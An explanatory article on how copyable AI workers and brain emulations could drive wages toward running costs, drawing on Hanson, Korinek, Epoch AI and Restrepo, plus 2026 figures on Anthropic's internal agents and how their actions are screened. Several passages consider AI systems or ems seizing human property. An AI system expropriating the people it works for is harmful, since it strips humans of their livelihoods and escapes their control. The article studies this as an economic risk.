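# Malthusian growth of AI populations and the fate of human property

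## Copyable workers, subsistence and rent

Malthusian growth of AI populations is a scenario in which AI systems can do the work people do, firms can copy those systems for the price of more hardware, and their number grows until each one earns only what it costs to run. It is named after Thomas Robert Malthus, an English economist who described a similar limit for human populations in 1798. Once AI earnings fell to running costs, few people could live on wages, because an employer could buy the same work for the cost of running one more copy. The rest would have to live off property or what others agreed to give them.

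The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He wrote about "uploads", software that reproduces the behaviour of a particular human brain, which he later renamed ems, short for emulations. Other economists have since applied much of the same reasoning to AI of any design. They all draw on a two-century-old theory of land, labour and population, which a small farming example can explain.

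### Malthus and Ricardo in one valley

Suppose several landowners hire workers to farm a valley with good soil and no room to expand. The land is a fixed factor, an input whose supply can't be increased by investment. With four workers the valley yields 200 sacks of grain a year, and with nine it yields 300. Each new worker adds to the harvest, but less than the one before, because the earlier workers already do the most important jobs and the later ones weed a second time or dig over the stony corners. Economists call the extra output from one more worker the marginal product of labour.

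The marginal product also sets the wage. A landowner keeps hiring until the next worker would add less than his wage. Workers are interchangeable here, so none can demand more than the last one hired gets, and competition between landowners keeps the wage from falling much below what that last worker adds. Whatever remains after wages goes to the landowners as rent, the income from owning a fixed factor.

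The figures below illustrate a case where the harvest equals 100 times the square root of the number of workers. The marginal product is then 50 divided by that square root.

| Workers | Harvest (sacks) | Wage per worker | All wages | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 300 | about 17 | 150 | 150 |
| 16 | 400 | 12.5 | 200 | 200 |
| 25 | 500 | 10 | 250 | 250 |

Malthus added the effect of wages on population. Suppose a worker needs at least 10 sacks a year for food, shelter and raising the next generation. This is the subsistence cost. While the wage is above 10, more children survive and the number of workers rises, which lowers the marginal product and therefore the wage. Growth stops at 25 workers, when the wage reaches 10. If the population overshoots to 36, the wage drops to a little over 8 sacks, and hunger and early death reduce the population again.

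Better technology does not help workers for long. Suppose a new plough doubles the harvest for any given number of workers. The 25 workers' wage jumps to 20 sacks, their families grow, and the population climbs until the wage is back at 10, which happens at 100 workers. The valley now produces 2,000 sacks and holds four times as many people, each as poor as before, and the rent has risen from 250 sacks to 1,000.

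David Ricardo explained in 1817 why population growth enriches landowners even if they do nothing. As the population grows, farming spreads to poorer soil, where a worker barely produces his own keep. A worker on better soil could end up there instead, so he can't demand more than he would earn on the poor soil, and the landowner collects the rest of what he produces as rent.

### How industrial economies escaped

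Anton Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, compares the farming age with the industrial age by writing down what each one made its output from. For the Malthusian age he uses

Y = A · F(T, L)

where Y is output, T is land, L is labour and A is the level of technology, which hardly moved. Land was scarce and people could multiply, so competition pressed their marginal product down to subsistence. In strictly economic terms, he writes, "the marginal human was dispensable". For the industrial age he uses

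Y = A · F(K, L)

with K for capital, meaning machines, buildings and the like. Investment can enlarge K without any obvious limit, and A now rises steadily. Labour grows so slowly that economists usually take its quantity as given. The scarce input had become the worker. Output in the advanced countries has grown about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution, and on Korinek's account wages rose along with it because each worker had ever more capital and better technology to work with.

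Wealth per head rose in industrial economies partly because machines raised output quickly and partly because people had fewer children. Had every couple raised four children, the population would have doubled each generation, growing by roughly 2.5 percent a year, and this would have offset much of the gain. Most industrial populations grew more slowly. Hanson found that theory alone cannot settle whether wealth per head rises or falls. Family size depends on wealth, the cost of children and what parents value, and the record of the last few centuries suggests only that current values favour rising wealth per head.

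He also doubted that the record is long enough to rely on. It covers a few centuries, or about a dozen generations, and small groups with a taste for very large families might in time make up most of humanity. He was reassured because evolution changes human values slowly, and if economic growth kept accelerating as it had in the past, it would soon exceed the fastest rate at which humans can reproduce. The human escape from Malthus thus rests on parents' choices and on a biological limit to how fast people can reproduce.

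### Why copying could bring the limit back

A copyable worker is an AI or an emulated mind (an "upload") that can be duplicated, skills included, for roughly the cost of the hardware that runs the copy. Copyable workers can multiply faster than humans because a copy starts with the original's training, while a human needs some twenty years of care and schooling before starting work. Hanson concluded that the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies for them, provided that someone paid the factories. He thought money and politics could still limit that growth.

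He illustrated how copying leads to low wages with the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She does not much care whether there are more of her, but she will agree to be copied if the copy can expect a life worth living. As long as lawyers' fees are well above the minimum needed for that, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay it out of earnings. So she keeps agreeing, and each new lawyer lowers fees a little, until they reach the least she would accept. Even if most uploads refused to live this way, a few willing ones could supply the entire market, and many of the contract lawyers still in work would be copies of a single person.

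Hanson allowed for some friction. Early uploads without ordinary bodies would be at a disadvantage in many jobs, employers need time to absorb newcomers, and a large family of identical minds may do badly in work that depends on originality. He also noted that a family could agree to limit its numbers to keep its price up. The fall to subsistence therefore depends on several sellers of copies competing, with none able to stop the others from making more. Under that competition, a company that owns its AI systems makes the same calculation as the lawyer and runs another copy whenever the copy earns more than it costs.

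Land plays no part in the lawyer's story. In the valley, wages fell because each worker had less soil to work with. For the contract lawyers they fall because anybody can add to the supply at a known cost, and no wage can stay above that cost for long. Korinek's formula for an age of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual task) makes a similar point:

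Y = A · F(K, L + M)

M stands for computers and robots that can completely replace a worker, and it is added to labour. If investment can increase every input, output grows faster than ever while the marginal product of labour declines. Such an economy could boom while workers earn starvation wages. Korinek thinks land, energy and raw materials will probably be harder to multiply, and he expects land in particular to rise in value. Where such an input is essential, its owners are in the same position as the valley's landowners.

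Unlike copyable workers, ordinary automation changes what a worker can do without changing the number of workers. A tractor, for example, still needs a driver. Automation can still hurt workers. Korinek describes a race in which machines push wages down by taking over tasks, while the growing stock of capital makes people more valuable in the tasks that remain. People can do well as long as some necessary tasks are left for them. A copyable worker can take those tasks too, and it affects wages as if another trained adult had joined the labour market overnight.

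### What it costs to keep a copy going

An AI worker's subsistence cost is hardware, energy, cooling and space, as a human's is food and shelter, but much of what the AI needs gets cheaper. Korinek cites Moore's Law, the observation that the efficiency of computer chips doubles about every two years, which has roughly held for more than half a century. If the whole cost of an AI worker followed that trend, one that cost 20,000 dollars a year to run would cost 625 dollars a year ten years later. Korinek also notes that an Nvidia chip sold for around 60,000 dollars in 2024, partly because few factories could make it, and he is certain that the same computing power will be much cheaper within a few years.

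The calculation is uncertain, partly because electricity and building land do not follow Moore's Law. The cost of the AI workers that employers want may also fall more slowly than the cost of computing, since newer systems often use more computing for each task. Korinek notes this about models that reason at length before they answer. If customers keep moving up to larger models, the subsistence cost of the typical AI worker could fall slowly or stay flat for a time.

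But the direction matters more than the pace. The peasants in Malthus's account earned little, but enough to feed themselves, whereas a wage equal to the running cost of software might not feed anyone. Suppose that copyable workers arrive in the valley (with the old plough) and need only 1 sack a year each. Their number grows to 2,500, the harvest reaches 5,000 sacks, the wage falls to 1 sack, and the rent comes to 2,500. The 25 people who lived there before can now earn only a tenth of what they need by working. If they own the land in equal shares, though, each of them receives 100 sacks a year in rent, ten times subsistence.

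### AI agents at work in 2026

Today's AI workers are agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released some of the most detailed figures on their use. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers how much of the company's research AI carries out and how well people oversee it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the agents that employees direct interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked.

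These hours are not equivalent to human hours, because agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which reports on the same study. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck, because even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Claude does not yet work without human involvement in any part of the research that Anthropic measured. People are still the scarce input there, much as in Korinek's industrial age, although junior technical positions have also become a smaller share of the company's hiring. All of this evidence comes from one firm, which sells the product it is measuring and has gone further than most in using it.

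In *The Fertility Crash Will Make the World a Small Town*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) expects the number of AIs to run into the billions while human populations shrink. He thinks this will raise the financial returns to being human, because many jobs will still require a person who can handle the physical world or win other people over. A rising ratio of AIs to people makes each person more valuable if AIs and people do different parts of the same work, but less valuable if AIs can do every part. The figures from Anthropic fit Cowen's picture for now, but they don't show how long agents will keep needing someone to answer them. Korinek accepts that customers may continue to want human therapists, athletes and priests, though he suspects that many such niches will shrink.

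### Earning a living and owning one

Companies own today's AI workers. Anthropic decides how many agents run and what they work on, and screens each of their actions before it takes effect. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that the screening blocked about one in 47,000 decisions in August, out of more than a billion. The company owns whatever the agents' work earns. Hanson's lawyer, in contrast, owns herself, keeps her fees, pays for her own hardware and may hold property.

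Under either arrangement, a person whose labour sells for less than the cost of food and shelter has to become a rentier, someone who lives from owning things, or else depend on transfers. Korinek favours transferring a "small sliver" of the rapidly rising output to workers whose labour has lost its value. This could leave everybody better off, though he adds that the politics may be difficult. Both solutions rely on the conduct of others, since a land title gets its value from courts upholding it and neighbours accepting it, and a pension from a government continuing to pay it.

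The 25 owners in the valley live well as long as the 2,500 copies, or whoever directs them, hand over half the harvest every year. The owners could lose the land if someone took it without full payment (expropriation), whether by force, by a vote or by a change in the law. They could also lose it gradually, by selling a field whenever they were short of money. Either way they would be dispossessed, meaning that they would no longer own enough to live on.

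## Why wages fall when workers can be copied

### How the least demanding lawyer sets the fee

The contract lawyer in Hanson's example agrees to be copied as long as each copy can expect a life worth living, so how far fees fall depends on what she counts as worth living. She adds a copy's expected fees to the income from any savings it starts with, and compares the total with some minimum standard of living.

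Suppose lawyers earn 100,000 dollars a year, and a copy's running costs and loan repayments come to 15,000. One uploaded lawyer would find life worthwhile with 5,000 dollars left over, so she agrees to be copied at any fee above 20,000. Another, equally good at the job, wants 65,000 left over and stops at 80,000. At first both make copies. Once fees drop below 80,000, only the first lawyer keeps making them, until fees reach 20,000. The second can accept that fee or leave the trade. Her refusal to make more copies does not keep fees up, because clients can hire as many copies of the first lawyer as they want.

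Hanson measures these wages per contract, not per hour, so a mind that drafts quickly can undercut the others and still live fairly well. Fees would also fall in trades that no upload has learned, because lenders could finance copies to train for any profession that pays more than an upload's minimum plus the cost of training. Hanson expected this even if uploading were very expensive or few people volunteered, though it would happen more slowly.

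Sellers could still keep fees up in some trades. Training a mind may cost a lot and copying it very little, so a seller might charge well above the cost of one more copy to recover the investment, as software companies do. A few willing uploads could also agree to keep fees high, as a single family could.

The lawyer's story covers a single trade, where clients want a limited number of contracts, so extra lawyers soon run out of valuable work. If copies entered every trade at once, there would also be more goods, more tools and more business to write contracts about, so predicting wages would require a model of the whole economy.

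### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 2001, built such a model from a standard formula for output:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

L is labour, K is capital, M is ordinary computers and A is the level of technology. (Korinek uses M for machines that replace workers.) The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With α = 0.25, for example, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent. Hanson then divides labour into

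L = H + U

where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them. A unit of U costs the same as an ordinary computer.

While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise with output per person. Cheaper ordinary computers contribute to this growth. Eventually machine workers become cheap enough to pay for themselves. Investors then buy whichever earns more per dollar, ordinary computers or machine workers, until both earn the same. Humans compete with machine workers, so a human's wage has to match what a machine worker earns.

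A machine has to earn the interest on its price plus the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. Suppose a machine that can replace one worker costs 100,000 dollars, the interest rate is 10 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, a rate of decline of about 35 percent a year. The machine has to earn about 45,000 dollars a year. Two years later, an equivalent new machine costs 50,000 dollars and has to earn only about 22,500 a year, and a person who does the same work can't charge more. Wages therefore halve every two years along with computer prices. A steep rise in interest rates could delay the fall, but in Hanson's model interest rates are constant once growth is steady.

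Total output grows much faster at the same time. In steady growth, the model gives

growth of Y = (growth of A + α · growth of H + γ · rate of fall in computer prices) / (1 − β − γ)

Hanson chose values he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology improving by 1 percent a year, the human population growing by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halving every two years. Without machine workers, the numerator is 1 + 0.375 + 0.69, or about 2.07 percent, and the denominator is 0.48, so the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year.

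With machine workers, people can buy labour at computer prices. Labour's exponent of 0.25 therefore applies to the rapid fall in computer prices instead of the slow growth of the human population. The numerator becomes 1 + 0.27 × 34.7, or about 10.4 percent, the denominator shrinks to 0.23, and growth jumps to 45 percent.

| Who does the work | Exponent on human labour | Growth per year | Doubling time |
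|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, with ordinary computers | 0.25 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines, apart from a few exclusively human jobs | 0.05 | about 31% | 27 months |
| Machines in every job | 0 | 45% | 18 months |

In the middle row, customers want some services from a real human, perhaps for the status, so human wages again rise with world output. A wage based on 0.05 of output is a fifth of one based on 0.25, but at 31 percent growth it would recover in under six years. That recovery depends on the owners of capital continuing to spend a twentieth of their fast-growing income on human services.

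The machines themselves get poorer because their population grows faster than total output. For total output to grow at 45 percent a year while output per worker falls at 35 percent, the number of workers has to grow at about 80 percent a year. Hanson calls this a Malthusian result.

He added that human income can still rise rapidly if humans keep a constant share of capital, including machine workers that they own or have lent money to. In his example, a family with a fixed share would see its income from capital grow roughly fifteenfold in six years, while the wage fell to an eighth of its starting level. To keep its share, the family would have to reinvest as much of its income as other owners do, and its property would have to be safe from seizure.

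Hanson checked that the result did not depend on machines suddenly becoming able to do everything. In a version of his model where computers take over one type of job after another, their share of job types could rise from 25 to 75 percent in four years if people's advantage over computers was three times larger in the harder jobs than in the easier ones. When he let technology improve with experience, growth accelerated even more sharply.

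Hanson's timing has held up less well. He cited his own very uncertain projection, based on past growth, that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. Nothing close to that has happened. His model assumes that firms can build machines instantly and that doubling every input less than doubles output. He made the second assumption to keep growth steady, and he acknowledged that growth theorists often assume otherwise.

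### Land that nobody can copy

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has given a reason why growth might run into diminishing returns. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (published in 2025) starts from an imaginary copy of the Earth. Two identical Earths, with the same people, machines and land, would produce twice as much as one, so output should double when every input doubles. But investors can't make more land. The essay adds it to the formula as a fixed input W:

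Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

If AI workers and capital double while land stays the same, output less than doubles and the wage falls.

How far wages fall depends on c, the share of output that goes to land and other fixed inputs. In the valley, that share is half, so a hundredfold increase in workers cut the wage to a tenth. If the share were only 10 percent, a thousandfold increase in both workers and capital would cut the wage by half, and technology twice as good would make up the loss. Cutting the wage to a tenth would take a ten-billion-fold increase. But the share might not stay that small. If producers can't easily replace energy or land, the owners of these inputs will receive more of the income as the inputs get scarcer.

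Epoch AI also describes a way wages could fall sooner. AI workers could multiply faster than the things they need to work with, since the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Epoch AI acknowledges that the AIs would also help build infrastructure and do research, and thinks wages could well rise for many years after AGI arrives.

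The pessimistic long-run forecast rests on the idea that technology must eventually stop improving. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, nothing offsets the downward pressure of scarce inputs on wages. The need for food limited how far the wages of Malthus's peasants could fall, but wages can now fall to the cost of the energy an AI needs. People might then be unable to afford food, because the same land could be more profitable for computing than for farming. Korinek has modelled this as competition between two populations that live on the same resources.

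Epoch AI guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. The argument from physical limits is persuasive for the very distant future but provides little evidence about 2045. The 2045 forecast depends mostly on whether AI workers multiply faster than other capital and whether new technology offsets the effect on wages. Epoch AI is more optimistic about human welfare than about wages, since people could live on investments, government support or charity, although it does not rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

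### If everything can grow together

Suppose the valley had unlimited good soil and clearing a field was as easy as making a worker. The 2,500 copies would work 2,500 fields and earn 10 sacks each, just as 25 people did on 25 fields. Each copy would still cost only 1 sack a year to run, so its owner could spend the other 9 on more copies and more fields. The valley would grow very quickly without the wage falling. The low running cost of copies therefore lowers wages across an economy only if something keeps the rest of the economy from growing as fast as the number of copies.

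*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) proves a general version of this. It assumes that AI can do every job with enough computing power, and that this power grows without limit. A person's wage then settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace them. That value does not fall to zero, because computing power has other uses.

Restrepo also shows that total wages can't be lower than before AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. A competitive economy already uses its workers where they add the most, so the group must be earning at least that much outside the zone. Individual workers can still lose much of their income when machines learn the last task that only they could do.

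The proof assumes, as Restrepo acknowledges, that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land, people in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for it, and the argument no longer holds for wages. It still shows that wages and land income combined would rise, but that helps only people who own land.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, also assume constant returns and argue that automation can raise wages even as it reduces labour's share of output. They estimate that labour's share is above the wage-maximising level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should help workers. They attribute 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. But machines in those decades took over only some tasks. Once labour's share falls far enough, further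 declines also lower wages.

Even with constant returns, investors choose which kinds of capital to build. If a data centre is more profitable than a tractor, they may stop buying tractors, and the people who drive them will become less productive.

### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study how wages change as machines take over more work. They divide work into tasks and rank them by how much computing each one needs. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking over uneven ground needs a lot. People can do every task, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises over time. The economy needs every task, and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another.

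Each advance in automation makes the economy more productive, because plentiful machines replace scarce people, but it also crowds people into fewer tasks. At first the productivity gain has the larger effect on wages. In one example with ten units of capital per worker, total wages rise until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent as machines take over roughly the next tenth. Wages stop falling when so few tasks are left for people that some have to do the same tasks as machines. From then on, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

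Investment can make people scarce again, so wages depend on what Korinek described as a race between automation and capital. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages eventually collapse if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18 percent a year. If it shrinks by less than 9 percent a year, faster automation makes wages grow faster.

Their simulations show how different the results can be:

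- If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages keep pace.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, and the economy ends up growing by 18 percent a year.
- If it takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves behind many tasks that are very hard to automate, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year.

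With the starting values used in the simulations, wages fall to a little over a third of their initial level. That figure comes from the assumption that one unit of labour does as much as one unit of capital in any automated task, so we can't use it to judge whether people could live on the wage or would starve.

Korinek and Suh find that the outlook for wages is considerably worse when production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as minerals. They give this input 10 percent of output and rerun the slow scenario, in which people always have some tasks to themselves. Wages now peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers are no longer scarcer than capital. The fixed supply makes further investment unprofitable, so capital stops growing while automation continues, and wages fall. This suggests that a fixed input can matter sooner than its small share of output implies. The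 calculation leaves out improvements in technology, however, and when Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well, all incomes rise, including wages.

### Work that stays human

Wages could also hold up if people keep some of the work. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society may choose to leave to humans even when machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, labour remains scarce and wages continue to grow. Slowing automation could also benefit workers substantially, but the economy would forgo a growing part of its potential output.

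Restrepo doubts that people will insist on human service for long. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, is available at any hour, and never tires, and asks whether patients would still choose a human. He expects some work, such as hospitality and live performance, to stay human because the compute needed to replace people there is worth more elsewhere. But pay in these jobs is still limited, since customers will switch to AI if human workers cost more than that compute.

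People may keep physical work longer than mental work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions to reflect an old observation in robotics that seeing, moving and handling objects can take far more computing than mathematics or logic. If essential physical tasks need enough compute, people can keep doing them for a long time and keep receiving a share of a growing output. This result requires compute to stay scarce relative to those tasks. With unlimited compute, it holds only if some tasks are impossible to automate.

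### What comparative advantage promises

Some economists reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, a principle that goes back to Ricardo. Suppose that in one day an AI system can draft 20 contracts or cook 40 meals, while a person can draft one contract or cook ten meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up half a contract for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a tenth. Both gain if the person cooks, the AI drafts, and they trade at a price between a tenth and half of a contract per meal.

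This is correct, but it does not guarantee a living wage. As Epoch AI points out, a job always exists for someone who will accept a low enough wage. The AI could cook the person's ten meals in a quarter of a day, so if the AI rents for 20 dollars a day, the person can't charge more than 5 dollars for a day's cooking. If AI systems get cheaper, the person's earnings fall too.

Comparative advantage does not reserve any occupation for people. Restrepo explains that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one can produce both goods, and its costs then determine their relative prices. An AI economy with enough computing power would both draft contracts and cook meals.

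Gains from trade are relative to what a person could produce alone. In the valley, someone with one of the 25 fields could grow 20 sacks a year alone. With copies working the land, the same person receives 100 sacks a year in rent and can earn another sack by working. A hired hand without land can't grow anything alone, so he also gains from trade by earning one sack a year, but he needs ten to survive.

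### When the Malthusian result holds

The number of copies will grow until wages fall to subsistence only if copying is cheap and a copy can do the whole job. Anthropic's agents can't yet do a whole job without people.

Somebody also has to want more copies. Hanson thought growth in uploads could stop early if almost no capable upload considered a copy worth making at the going wage. He did not expect this to last, because the uploads most willing to live on little would soon make up most of the population. A company that owns its AI systems only has to expect a profit from more copies to want them.

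The argument assumes that nothing effectively limits the number of copies. A legal cap would keep wages up if governments could enforce it, and so would an agreement among the owners of the best systems. Without such limits, Hanson expected the number of copies to grow until workers were so poor that any further cut in their living standard would make them too unproductive to afford even the lower standard.

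Finally, something essential has to be scarce; otherwise, wages can hold steady or rise. Economists dispute this condition most. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the research, conclude that full automation could move wages in either direction, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the kinds of technology people develop. They are much more confident that labour's share of output would plummet. Even if wages held up, most income would go to whoever owned the machines, the land and the AI workers.

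## The emulation economy of The Age of Em

Growth models predict wages and output but describe little of the society in which copyable workers would live. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, tried to describe all of it, from the plumbing of its cities to its religion. He assumed that within a century or so, engineers would learn to scan human brains and run them on computers, before anyone wrote software that could match a person at most jobs. He also assumed competitive markets and light regulation, then applied standard results from economics, physics and the social sciences. He claimed only that, if those assumptions hold, the analysis would usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations, a figure the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016).

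### Who the ems are and how they live

Employers who can copy anyone will copy the best workers. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson expected most ems to be copies of the best few hundred humans. In the book, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, where a clan is all the copies of one person. He compares the originals of these clans with Olympic champions and heads of state. Most working ems feel about 50 or older, because he expects them to be most productive at that age.

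Ems live in a few hot, crowded cities, with cooling pipes filling about half the space. Most work and relax in virtual reality, although Hanson guessed in his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that perhaps 20 percent would do physical jobs. Ems leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while.

Ems crowd together partly because they think so fast. Twice the hardware can run an em twice as fast, and a typical em thinks about 1,000 times faster than a human. At that speed, two ems have to be within about 15 kilometres to talk naturally. A signal covers that distance and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which feels to them like a tenth of a second feels to us.

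Hanson based this speed on the length of a career. Brains become less flexible with experience, so after a century or a few centuries of subjective time an em can no longer compete with younger ones. He explained in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that office workers would run fast enough to fit a career into the time the economy takes to double. At 1,000 times human speed, an em gains a century of experience in about five weeks.

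Most of the work falls to "spurs", copies that start work fresh in the morning and end or retire a few hours later. A copy that stops after eight hours needs a third as much hardware time as an em who works eight hours and rests for sixteen. But a spur's experience is lost, so spurs suit tasks that don't build on each other. In an example from Slate Star Codex, a hospital saves a copy of a surgeon after a good night's sleep and runs a new copy from that save whenever the current one gets tired.

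Many people would call this killing the surgeon. Hanson thinks ems would regard it as a part of their lives that they chose not to remember. Alexander adds that only some ems need to feel this way, because those ems will be the ones who volunteer.

A copy could also retire by running more slowly. In Alexander's example, an em costs 100 dollars a year to run at normal speed, so running it at a thousandth of that speed costs 10 cents. Savings of 10 dollars at 1 percent interest would pay for this indefinitely. The em would experience about a week for every twenty calendar years, and would remain vulnerable to any war or revolution that reached its data centre.

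### What sets their wages and growth

Hanson told io9 that an em's wage has three parts: the cost of running its hardware, its share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If hardware costs $1,000 a year, training an accountant costs $1 million, and 10,000 copies share the training cost over one year, each copy has to earn $1,100 plus the extra.

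Hanson expects that with about 1,000 scanned humans and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Talented ems would earn little extra, since brilliant ems would be as plentiful as any others. Employers who now hire janitors instead of lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more lawyers.

Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income than they do today. This is compatible with forecasts that human labour's share will fall sharply, because the wages go to ems. An em spends most of its wage on computers, energy and cooling, so much of the money goes to the owners of those resources.

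The em economy doubles about once a month, compared with once every 18 months in Hanson's 2001 model. Hanson had two reasons for choosing the monthly figure. First, one 3D printer could make about half of its own parts in three days, so it could copy itself in five weeks if the other parts took ten times longer, and in an em economy factories would produce workers as well as machines. Second, farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. A similar jump would bring the doubling time to between a week and a month.

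He estimated from the same pattern that the era would last only a year or two, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. Two years of monthly doubling would make the economy about 17 million times larger. He did not claim to know what would come next.

### What remains for humans

Humans can't earn wages in this economy, so they all have to retire. As a group they are rich, because they own the land, shares, bonds and patents from which the em economy grows. Their share of the world's wealth falls while their total wealth rises quickly. Suppose humans start with 90 percent of all wealth and the economy doubles every month for a year, making it 4,096 times larger. If their share has fallen to 10 percent by then, their wealth has still grown about 455-fold.

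But this leaves open how they divide it. Hanson told io9 that people without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans". He thought ems might offer them the chance to become ems themselves, and that some rich people might employ human servants as status symbols. He told MIT IDE that the change could take as little as five years once it began, and that everybody should have assets or insurance beforehand. Once wages collapse, people can no longer build up assets from their earnings.

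The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, objected on the economics site Econlib to the book's description of humans as marginal. He compared them with shareholders, who do none of the hands-on work but whom nobody would call dominated by the rank and file. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agreed that humans could own most of the em world for a while, and said he had used the words of people who disliked the prospect of no longer being at the centre of events. He saw a "reasonable hope" that ems would leave human property alone, but Caplan argued that even a small risk of seizure in each em generation would add up quickly.

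### Whether output could double every month

Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He listed obstacles such as zoning, regulation, and a scarcity of natural resources and suitable locations, and pointed out that if ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate.

Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to rule out farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them, and a city or nation that removed the obstacles to an em economy might quickly dominate the world. In *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, he added that growth rates had jumped more than fiftyfold twice before.

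Caplan replied in a Bet On It post, *The Age of Em*, that each monthly doubling would run into new bottlenecks sooner than the one before. He put the chance of monthly doubling at no more than one in a million, even if ems arrive, and predicted that at least 95 percent of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

Economists still make a similar objection about AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes work by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti on "weak links", the tasks that hold back output no matter how fast the others become. Their calculations suggest that AI will raise output by about 4 percent by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

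Hanson's evidence that the economy would double about every month is thin. A printer that copies itself still needs mines and power stations to supply it, and two earlier jumps in growth are a small sample for predicting the size of a third. His reply to Caplan shows that bottlenecks can be overcome, but not how quickly. The fall in wages does not depend on monthly doubling, however, since wages also collapsed in his 2001 model, where growth was slower.

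The growth rate matters most to people with small savings. If wages collapsed while investments earned 4 percent a year, someone who needed $30,000 a year would have to own $750,000. If investments doubled every month, $30,000 would earn another $30,000 in the first month. Slower growth would therefore ruin many people who would become rich in Hanson's scenario.

They would be safer if growth were slow because ems did some work badly, since humans would then still have jobs.

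### How near is near subsistence

In his 2016 review of *The Age of Em* on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey asked whether wages near subsistence were 1 percent or 50 percent above it. He thought Hanson had hinted at 50 percent and worried that short summaries of the book would hide the difference. He also doubted that ems were poor in any objective sense, since one could equally call them rich people with high living costs.

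In *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson admitted that he had not estimated the margin because he lacked a strong basis for it. He then guessed at it from differences in productivity. In the United States today, productivity at the 90th percentile is about twice that at the 10th, and in developing countries it is about five times. He expected competition among ems to reduce this ratio to 1.1 or 1.2. If the least productive ems can only just cover their costs, the others have a little to spare, which Hanson put at roughly two extra hours a day for the typical em. He expected most of them to spend that time competing for status, perhaps at work.

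This suggests a margin of 10 or 20 percent, closer to McCluskey's lower figure than to his higher one. A smaller margin would also slow the fall in the human share of wealth, because ems with 1 percent to spare could buy very little property, while ems with 50 percent to spare could save and buy more.

Other reviewers doubted that wages would fall so far. Peter St Onge estimated them at ten billion times subsistence because building and maintaining the em world would cost so little. Hanson thought St Onge had failed to imagine how little one more worker might add to output. Neerav Kingsland suggested that copying oneself might become taboo, like teenage pregnancy. Hanson replied that if ems broke the taboo as often as teenagers get pregnant, wages would still fall.

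### Whether ems would be miserable

Hanson noted that nearly all humans before the industrial era lived near subsistence. Caplan doubted that this would comfort any parent thinking about a child's future. Hanson also argued that poverty would be less painful for ems. They would not go hungry or fall ill, beautiful virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running their minds, and they could look forward to a slow retirement. He expected that they would work perhaps 12 hours a day and that most would be glad to exist.

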